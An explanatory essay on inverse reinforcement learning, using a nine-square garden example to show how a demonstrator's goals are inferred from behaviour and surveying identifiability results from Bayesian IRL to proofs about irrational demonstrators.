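# Inferring human intent from demonstrations: what behaviour can reveal and how much evidence is enough

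## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what a person wants from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a score for good and bad outcomes, and a system learns by trial and error to collect a high score. IRL instead infers the score from behaviour. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists have worked on versions of the problem. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter function for travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 percent.

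Inferring a goal from behaviour can go wrong in two ways. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, in which case watching for longer does not help. When watching for longer would help, the observer may stop too early. Both problems appear in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A garden with mud in it

Suppose a garden is divided into nine squares, three by three, with a pond on the middle square. A woman standing in the middle of the bottom row wants to reach the goal square, a gate in the top right corner. She can go right and get there in three steps, but the first lands her in mud, or she can go left around the pond and stay dry, which takes five steps.

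The *environment* consists of the squares, the moves the woman can make from each square, and the square each move leads to. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the word in this sense, to mean a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, without the rewards. A *reward function* supplies the rewards by scoring squares or moves, and it represents what the woman wants. Suppose hers gives 10 for reaching the gate and subtracts 1 for every step and another 4 for each step in mud.

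A *policy* is a rule for which move to make on each square, or the probability of making each move. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it yields, on average, from a given square onward. (Most papers multiply rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, but the garden is small enough to leave this out.) Going left has a value of 10 − 5 = 5 and going right has a value of 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so going left is the best policy from where she stands. The *regret* of a policy is the best policy's value minus its own, so going right has a regret of 2.

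Now suppose an observer watches her go left. Her walk is a *demonstration* and she is the *demonstrator*. If the observer knows the garden and what the gate and the steps are worth to her, the walk gives information about the penalty she assigns to mud. If that penalty were less than 2, the short route would have been better, so it must be at least 2, provided she made no mistake. The observer can't tell from the walk whether it is 2.5 or 400.

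Grids like this one are a common test bed in the field. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses one with mud, water, lava, a goal, and a "jail" square with no way out.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the actions

A system that has to walk through the garden could simply copy what the woman did. This is imitation learning, and its advantage is that it needs no theory of why she went left. As Rawat and Rust point out, it is an ordinary problem of predicting actions from situations, and it works whether or not the actions were any good. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), by contrast, needs the extra assumption that she was pursuing something, more or less competently.

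One reason to infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour is that environments change. If the mud dries up, an imitator still goes left, because the recorded behaviour goes left. A system that has inferred the reward function can plan again and take the right-hand route, which is now worth 7 against 5 for the left. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason to prefer rewards, because they are in general the most compact and transferable description of a task and can be used to compute a new policy for a new environment. Economists have reached the same view. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so no past episode shows what Danes would do under a lower tax. Economists instead estimated the preferences behind people's car purchases and then simulated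 other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide.

The other answer is that demonstrators make mistakes. If the woman absent-mindedly goes right on one walk in eight, a system that copies her faithfully will do the same and lose 2 each time. A system that has inferred that she dislikes mud will go left every time. As Bajgar, Gould and colleagues note, such a system can outperform the person it learned from because it need not repeat that person's mistakes.

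Both advantages depend on the inferred reward being right, at least in the respects that matter for the new choice. A planner with a wrong reward function competently pursues something nobody wanted, whereas an imitator working from a poor record of behaviour does odd things in unfamiliar situations.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

An engineer could also write the reward function by hand. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that for driving, this would mean listing every behaviour that matters and weighting each one, down to how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more general argument about the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and machines optimise it. He argues that outside artificial settings such as chess, people will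 almost never specify the objective completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine pursues the faulty version more effectively.

Russell proposes three principles in its place: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He takes behaviour broadly, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he counts choices, inaction, commands, requests and even artifacts and social structures as evidence.

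Russell's middle principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, is the unusual one. He anticipates the objection that such a machine could average the possible objectives and pursue the result, which seems to return to the standard model of pursuing a fixed objective. Russell replies that averaging is harmless only if the machine can't learn more. If it can, it may do better to wait, ask, or leave things as they are, and a fixed average gives it no reason to do any of these. Assistance games, which model a machine and a person acting together when only the person knows the goal, build on this point.

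### From control theory to machine learning

The inverse problem was studied before it was used to infer human intent. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and its constraints and looked for the criterion that would lead to it. They solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance criteria that make a given control law optimal. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with quadratic performance criteria and a single control variable. In that setting, a stable control law is optimal for some such criterion exactly when its return difference, a measure of its feedback, has a size of at least one at every frequency.

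Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this line of research through work on utility functions and on firms' demand for labour. It connects that research with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people change how they make decisions when the rules around them change, so a model fitted to old decisions can predict new ones wrongly.

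Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. In Ramachandran and Amir's restatement, he asked how to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large, and it always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

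To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. As The Gradient explains, their algorithms favour a reward function that puts a wide gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one and keeps rewards small, ideally zero on most squares. These preferences are sensible, but nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports them.

### Bayesian IRL, step by step

Ramachandran and Amir's system assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing a single one.

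The *prior* is the set of probabilities assigned before any demonstration is seen. It may be flat, or it may express knowledge about the kind of task. For a task with a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most squares are worth little and a few are worth a lot. They also prove that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours rewards near zero. The analyst's preferences built into that algorithm therefore amount to a prior.

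Next comes a *likelihood*, a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward function would act. Assuming perfect choice is risky here. Russell's illustration is a lost game of chess: the loser made a move that led by force to defeat, and a machine that takes all moves for perfect ones would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The usual remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always. In situation s, the probability of action a is

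P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *rationality coefficient* β says how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection.

Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the demonstrations:

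P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward).

The likelihood of a whole record is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions. Ramachandran and Amir justify this with two assumptions, that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not exploring, and that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout. Someone who is still learning the way through the garden violates both.

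The calculation is easy with a handful of candidate reward functions, but hard when every situation has its own unknown reward, because finding each candidate's Q-values requires solving a separate planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir sampled candidates by a random walk through the space of reward functions. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer the Q-values first and derive the rewards from them. This approach takes much less computation, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games.

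The Boltzmann model is also widely used with data other than demonstrations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of an AI model's outputs and a system infers a reward function from the comparisons.

### Two goals, then three

Back in the garden, let the observer consider two candidates. Under goal A mud costs 4, so left is worth 5 and right is worth 3. Under goal B mud costs 2, and both routes are worth 5. Only differences enter the Boltzmann formula, so one may as well say that under A left is worth 2 and right 0, and that under B they are worth the same. With β = 1,

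P(left | A) = e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, and P(left | B) = 0.5.

The observer starts with even odds between A and B and sees the woman go left. That choice is 0.881 / 0.5 = 1.76 times as probable under A as under B, so the odds on A rise from 1 to 1.76, a probability of 64 percent. Each further "left" multiplies the odds by 1.76 again. After five in a row, the probability of A is 94.4 percent, and after six it is 96.8 percent, above the customary 95 percent threshold.

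A single "right" is much stronger evidence against A than a single "left" is for it. It is 0.119 / 0.5 = 0.24 times as probable under A as under B, and after six lefts it would lower the probability of A to 88 percent. But a woman with goal A still goes right on about one walk in eight, so an observer should expect such drops.

How quickly the observer can infer the goal depends on β, which Bajgar, Gould and colleagues assume to be known, as does most related work. If the observer instead assumes that the woman chooses far less reliably, with β = 0.25, P(left | A) falls to 0.622. The same six walks then raise the probability of A only to 79 percent, and it takes fourteen lefts in a row to pass 95 percent.

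So far, more data has solved the problem. Now suppose that the muddy square is also the only one in full sun, and add a goal C, under which the woman does not mind mud but minds sun exactly as much as she minds mud under A. C gives every route the same value as A does, so it predicts every choice with the same probability on every square of the garden. Whatever she does multiplies the weights of A and C by the same number, so more observations in this garden cannot distinguish them.

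| "Left" choices in a row | Probability of A, with B as the only rival | Probability of A, with B and C as rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| 6 | 96.8% | 49.2% |
| 20 | more than 99.99% | just under 50% |

The walks rule out B but don't change how likely A is relative to C. An observer who began by thinking A nine times as likely as C will still think so after a million walks. A better estimate of β would not help, because A and C predict the same behaviour at every β. An observer who never considered C is in the worst position, because they would read 99.99 percent from the middle column and have no sign that an alternative was missing.

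### What "enough evidence" can mean

Whether twenty walks are enough depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer.

The most demanding aim is to *pin down the reward*, though this doesn't require the exact numbers. If a demonstrator always picks the best action, doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every reward in tasks that never end. Amin and Singh compare the choice between such versions to counting in dollars or in cents. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, up to differences that never affect behaviour. The difference between the mud and sun explanations matters because it would affect behaviour in some other garden, so by this standard the walks are never enough. The standard suits people who care about the motive itself, such as researchers who use IRL to understand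 mice in a maze, an example Bajgar, Gould and colleagues mention.

To get through this garden alone, a system needs only a policy with *low regret here*. Left is the best route under goals A and C and ties with right under B, so going left has no regret under any of the three. If these were the only possible goals, the system could go left without watching any walks. It needs evidence only about goals that would make left a mistake, and such evidence tends to come quickly. Under a goal D, for example, neither mud nor sun lowers the reward, so right is worth 7 and left 5. If A, B and D start out equally likely and β = 1, the probability of D falls to 1.4 percent after the system sees two walks to the left. The system can then be 98.6 percent sure that going left has no regret, although the probability of A is only 75 percent. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues draw the same distinction in general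 terms, noting that once it is clear which action is better in some situation, knowing the rewards there more precisely may not help in choosing how to act.

They formalise the aim as finding a policy whose value is within a margin ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. A set of demonstrations meets the matching condition, *demonstration sufficiency*, if regret given those demonstrations is below a chosen limit with at least a chosen probability. In the example, two walks meet this condition for a regret limit of 0.5 and a probability of 95 percent, but one walk does not. The probability comes from the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the candidate goals and the model of the demonstrator used to compute it.

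A reward inferred for use somewhere new must *transfer*. Imagine a second garden with two routes of equal length, one muddy and shaded, the other dry and in full sun. A system that settled on A takes the sunny route. If the truth is C, it has a regret of 4, and no number of further walks in the first garden could have revealed the error. Averaging the reward functions does not solve the problem either. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is best for the posterior-weighted average of the reward functions. But when A and C are equally likely, that average penalises mud and sun equally, so the two routes score the same and either choice has an expected regret of 2.

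Watching the woman in the second garden would help distinguish goal A from goal C. With β = 1, a demonstrator takes the dry, sunny route there with probability 0.982 if her goal is A and 0.018 if it is C. Starting from even odds, a single walk would make one of the two goals 98 percent likely.

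## Proofs about ideal demonstrators: which rewards behaviour can identify

However many walks an observer watched in the first garden, he could not tell whether the woman minded mud or sun. To find out how common such cases are, theorists assume unlimited data and an exactly correct model of the demonstrator. Cao and colleagues explain that if the demonstrator keeps returning to every situation, the observer can record how often each action follows, and these frequencies converge on the demonstrator's policy. Theorists therefore begin their proofs with the policy and work out which reward functions could have produced it.

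### The rewards that explain a perfect policy

Take first a demonstrator who always chooses the best action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell showed that a reward function explains such a policy exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. As Amin and Singh restate them, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

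(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each *state*, or situation, and γ is the discount factor. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table when actions follow π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state for someone who follows π forever. The inequality compares following π with taking action a once and then returning to π. If no such single departure increases the value in any state, π is optimal.

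Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The demonstrator stays in state 1 and switches out of state 2. With γ = 0.9, state 1 has a value of 10·R(1) and state 2 has a value of R(2) + 9·R(1). The difference is R(1) − R(2), so the inequalities all reduce to R(1) ≥ R(2), which is all an observer can learn from a perfect policy here. If there is a third state and the demonstrator heads for state 1 from anywhere, the observer learns that states 2 and 3 are no better than state 1, but not how 2 and 3 compare with each other.

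### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of remaining ambiguity. One, *representational* ambiguity, is the harmless choice of scale (dollars or cents, for example) and added constant. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states exactly when they become identical after each is shifted and rescaled so that its best state scores 1 and its worst 0. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

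A constant reward function fits any behaviour, however many experiments the observer runs. Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it recovers every non-constant reward function, whatever answer it gives when the demonstrator is indifferent.

Ambiguity is *experimental* when two goals lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in some other one. This is the harmful kind, and the ambiguity between mud and sun is an example. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x has any worth, or perhaps another square, y, has some worth too, and the agent passes through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x does. When the walls are moved to make a second maze, the agent's route shows that y has some worth. In a third maze, the agent prefers y when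 y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the discount factor were 0.8 and the agent stayed where it arrived, that preference would mean the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the reward at x.

A single environment can leave much of this ambiguity unresolved. Amin and Singh ran simulations on ten-by-ten grid mazes where the largest reward was 10. They tried many mazes, one at a time, and many settings of Ng and Russell's rule for picking one reward function. The rule had the agent's complete policy to work from, but even with the best combination of maze and setting, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

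### When the observer can build any environment

Amin and Singh then consider an observer who can build any environment on the same states. The number of environments this observer needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept in each rescaled reward.

The method has two stages. In the first, the observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the demonstrator in the current state and the other moves them to the other state in the pair. Whether they stay or move shows which state they prefer. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

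In the second stage, the demonstrator can no longer leave the best or the worst state. In every other state, one action keeps the demonstrator there for good, and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. A demonstrator who takes the gamble at α = 0.5 values the current state at no more than halfway between worst and best. The observer then tries α = 0.75, and so on. Each round halves the range of possible values for all the states at once.

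For a garden of nine squares, this means at most four rounds to find the best square, four to find the worst, and seven to confine all the others to ranges narrower than 0.01, so fifteen gardens in all. A thousand squares would need 27. The result shows that experimental ambiguity need not be permanent. But the method requires an observer who can make any step lead anywhere and a demonstrator who never errs, because one mistaken choice would send the search into the wrong half for good. Amin and Singh call that much control over the environment unrealistic, and they also present an algorithm that selects from a limited set of environments.

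### What a less than perfect demonstrator reveals

A perfect demonstrator's choices reveal only which action is best, while a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices also reveal how much better it is than the others, as long as the observer knows how the demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on the actions' values.

Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator who maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Such a person takes action a in state s with probability

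π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, and both V and Q include the bonuses. This is close to the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1/λ. The one difference is that Q now allows for the demonstrator's own randomness later on, where the Boltzmann-rational rule assumes perfect choices afterwards. The difference doesn't matter for identification: Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the two kinds of policy leave exactly the same things open.

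Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, so

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where f is the reward function, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′. Substituting and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), with v = V.

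The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues' first theorem is that *any* choice of v gives a reward function that produces the observed policy. We can check this by choosing some v, defining f by the formula, and calculating each action's value Q as if v were the correct value function. The result is λ log π(a | s) + v(s). For this demonstrator, the value of a state is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/λ) over the actions, which equals v(s) because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1. So v is consistent with f, and because γ is below 1, no other value function is. A demonstrator with reward f therefore follows π.

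Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With four states and three actions, there are 12 unknown rewards. The observer sees three action probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only two are independent. That gives 8 observed numbers and leaves four unknowns free, which are the values v(s), one for each state. Adding the same amount to all four values only adds a constant to the reward, so apart from that constant, three degrees of freedom remain.

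The part that v contributes is called *potential shaping*. It means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state (here Φ = −v). The demonstrator gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, and the two cancel once discounting is taken into account. Over a whole path, only the starting state's −Φ remains, and no action can change that. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that any other change, apart from scaling, can make the new optimal policy suboptimal under the original reward unless one assumes more about the environment.

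Economists found the same gap in their own models of choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and describes it as a property of the model that no better estimator can remove. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

### Two rewards behind one behaviour

Let the demonstrator with the two states choose "stay" and "switch" equally often in both, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. Taking v = (0, 0) and then v = (1, 0) in the formula gives two reward functions:

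| State and action | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.693 | −0.593 |
| State 1, switch | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| State 2, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 2, switch | −0.693 | −1.593 |

A person with the first reward function is indifferent. With the second, switching out of state 1 yields 0.9 more reward immediately but gives up a state worth 1 more on the next step, or 0.9 after discounting. The gain and loss cancel, so she also chooses between staying and switching with equal probability.

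In a changed environment where both actions keep her in state 1, her choice doesn't affect the future, so only the immediate reward matters. Under the first reward function she is still indifferent. Under the second she picks "switch" with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), about 71 percent. If the second is the true one, a system that has learned the first has no reason to prefer either action. If it always chooses "stay", it loses 0.9 on every step, for a total regret of 9.

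Practical methods use a convention to pick one of these reward functions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so selecting a single reward function requires a *normalisation*, an extra condition on the reward. One convention sets v to zero, which treats the logarithm of the policy as the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods do the equivalent without saying so, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never thinks ahead. Another convention sets the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. In the example, both conventions make the demonstrator indifferent between the actions, so both would be wrong about a person with the second reward function once the environment changed.

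### A second environment, discount factor or deadline

An observer who sees only one policy can't separate the reward for acting now from the value of where the action leads, but can often do so after seeing a second policy. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward function f(s, a) but differ in where their actions lead or in how much they discount the future. Each policy gives its own expression for f, and the two must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable if these equations have only one solution, up to an added constant.

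In the example, observing a second demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would be enough to tell the two reward functions apart. If she has the first, she still chooses each action half the time. If she has the second, the extra 0.9 from switching out of state 1 now outweighs the loss of 0.5, and she switches 60 percent of the time. Observing someone in the rewired environment would also distinguish the two.

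Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as they wrote it, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a routine calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix with two columns per state, one for each demonstrator's value of that state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The 1 is subtracted because a constant added to the reward can't be identified. When I and P are known, as they are for anyone who can simulate the environment, a computer can run this test before anyone collects demonstrations.

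The test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. A grid of 100 squares passed with two levels of slipperiness, where a move went to a random neighbouring square 20 or 40 percent of the time. It also passed with one level of slipperiness and two discount factors.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a realistic amount of data will be enough. Cao and colleagues note that the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies do not cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the second demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5. The reward would still be identifiable in principle, but she would switch out of state 1 with probability 50.25 percent instead of 50 percent. Telling these probabilities apart by two standard errors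 takes about 160,000 observed choices, compared with about 100 when the discount factor is 0.5. An observer who can choose the second environment should make it very different from the first.

Identifying the reward also requires knowing the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study demonstrators who share a reward function but plan over different horizons, and find that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when those horizons are unknown. In the example, suppose the second demonstrator switches 60 percent of the time and nobody knows her discount factor. Her behaviour fits the reward function with v = (1, 0) if her discount factor is 0.5, the one with v = (2, 0) if it is 0.7, and the one with v = (4, 0) if it is 0.8. Yao and colleagues built two algorithms that estimate the shared reward and each person's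 discount factor together and reproduce the demonstrators' policies.

A deadline can take the place of a second demonstrator. If nothing has value after a known end, the last decision before it reflects only immediate reward. In state 1, a person with the second reward function would switch 71 percent of the time on her last decision and 50 percent of the time on the one before. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a known end, a reward that stays the same over time is identifiable up to a constant if all the states can be reached in the same number of steps and the possible sequences of actions divide the time between states in enough different ways. A horizon of two decisions meets both conditions in the two-state example. The observer must know what the final state is worth to the demonstrator and watch many separate episodes, since one long record contains only one ending.

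Prior knowledge can also help. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can rule out the second reward function in the table, because it gives different rewards for staying and switching in the same state. Cao and colleagues work out when a single environment is enough to identify rewards of this kind, and Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition applies to two discount factors in a shared environment. Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the action is therefore as informative as a second demonstrator, if the assumption is true.

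### What stays hidden from any number of demonstrators

An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many people they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which changes on its own and isn't affected by the demonstrator's actions or the rest of the environment. The woman in the garden may enjoy sunny days, but she can't bring them about, so her enjoyment never affects which way she walks. An observer can add any amount to the reward for sunny days without changing the predicted behaviour in any garden or climate. This ambiguity is harmless while nobody can control the weather, but it would matter if a machine could change the weather on her behalf.

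Such environments are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but two demonstrators gave only 552.

Even so, the reward they recovered was good enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Every reward function that fits the earlier demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment if watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They also tested a grid in which wind pushes the agent about. Each demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed the set of possible rewards, and further ones did not. With four demonstrators, the reward was still not identifiable, but a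 system trained on the recovered reward acted optimally under new winds.

Another way to shrink the set is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues recovered the firm's reward exactly using three features: sales, the capital left after wear and tear, and the level of investment. Their theorem requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. The first garden fails this requirement because mud and sun fall on the same single square, which makes them identical as features. Changing the moves between the nine squares would not help, because the observer needs a square that has one without the other.

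The two-environment theorems also assume that f(s, a) stays the same when the environment changes. This is reasonable for someone who minds the effort of an action. But the woman minds landing in mud, so her reward for a move changes if it used to lead to mud and now leads to grass. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the outcome as well as on the state and the action, which makes transfer much harder. Suppose an action leads to one of two squares with equal probability. The observer can only learn the average reward, so rewards of 0 and 0 fit the behaviour as well as rewards of 10 and −10 do. If the first square becomes 90 percent likely in a new environment, the action's average reward is 0 with the first pair and 8 with the second.

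Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. They consider the state–action pairs whose transition probabilities differ, even slightly, between the old environment and the new one. For any choice of rewards for those pairs, some reward function produces exactly those rewards in the new environment but is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment. They note that this strong result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. If the woman's dislike of mud depends only on the square she is standing on, for instance, the observer can attach the rewards to squares, and this problem disappears. But the observer has to know that her dislike works this way, because her behaviour in a single garden would fit either kind of reward.

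Outcome-based rewards also reduce the shaping problem. Suppose the extra terms in the second reward function of the two-state example were attached to arriving in a state instead of to the actions. After the rewiring, both actions would lead to the same state and earn the same reward, so a person with that reward function would still choose between them at random. Shaping that depends on the outcome never changes which actions are best, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

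### Data other than demonstrations

Skalse and colleagues compare several sources of evidence about a goal by which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. In the table, a *path* runs from a starting state onwards, and a *fragment* is any finite stretch of behaviour. A noisy comparison follows the Boltzmann model. "Redistribution" means raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another so that the average stays the same.

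| Unlimited data from one environment | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Paths followed by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | The same, plus the rewards of steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and unreachable steps |
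| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | The same, plus scaling |
| Exact comparisons of fragments | At least scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps rewards in order and zero at zero; also impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most because they include comparing a single step with nothing at all. With β = 1, someone who prefers a step to nothing 73 percent of the time gives it a reward of 1. Exact comparisons reveal less because they show only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them. An observer who knows only that good beats middling and middling beats bad can't tell whether an even gamble between good and bad is preferable to middling. This is why Skalse and colleagues conclude that exact comparisons may not be enough for planning when outcomes are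 uncertain. Noisy comparisons reveal more only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the observer asks about the same pairs often enough to learn the percentages.

The ambiguity of most of these data sources doesn't matter if a system only needs an optimal policy for the environment where the data came from. All reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in that environment have the same optimal policies there. Combining two sources helps when each rules out reward functions that the other allows, but Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. An observer who plans to use the reward elsewhere will usually learn more from a new environment than from a new type of data.

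### Choosing when several rewards remain

Often no second environment is available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary reward function from the *feasible set*, the set of all reward functions that fit the data, and treat it as the true one. The user gets no warning of how bad the result might be. Lazzati and Metelli propose finding the largest loss each possible decision could have under any reward function in the set, then choosing the decision for which this largest loss is smallest.

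In the second garden, which has a muddy route and a sunny one, a system that settled on the wrong explanation lost 4. If there were also a third route that was dry and shaded but one step longer, it would be the robust choice, because taking it would lose 1 compared with the best route whether the woman minds mud or sun.

A Bayesian observer might choose differently. If mud were nine times as likely as sun to be what she minds, the sunny route would have an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than 1. Lazzati and Metelli justify their caution by the setting they study, where the observer knows which reward functions are possible but has no probabilities for them. Caution also has some merit when all the probabilities come from the prior, as they do for mud and sun, because no demonstration in the first garden could have corrected a bad prior. However, it lets one far-fetched candidate in the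 feasible set determine the decision.

The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how much the missing information matters. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given purpose. In the garden with three routes it is 1. If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the observer can stop collecting data even though the woman's motive is still unknown. If it isn't, Lazzati and Metelli advise gathering more feedback where possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee. The difficulty of the calculation depends on the data and the purpose. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one family of problems, in which the task is to judge how strongly a person would prefer one policy to another.

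## Proofs about demonstrators who make mistakes

The theorems about ideal demonstrators assume that the observer has a correct account of how a person turns goals into actions. Nobody has such an account of real people, who forget things, plan too few steps ahead and repeat the same mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn both a person's goal and their habits of error from behaviour alone.

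### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. As in the proofs about ideal demonstrators, the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, π = p(R), but has to infer p and R.

Every reward function is still possible, because any R can be paired with a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives, and this pair fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, the woman in the garden may hate the gate and love mud, if she walks left around the pond regardless of what she wants.

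This problem is worse than the ambiguity between mud and sun. Watching the woman in a second garden could distinguish those two explanations, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a planner can specify what she does in every garden.

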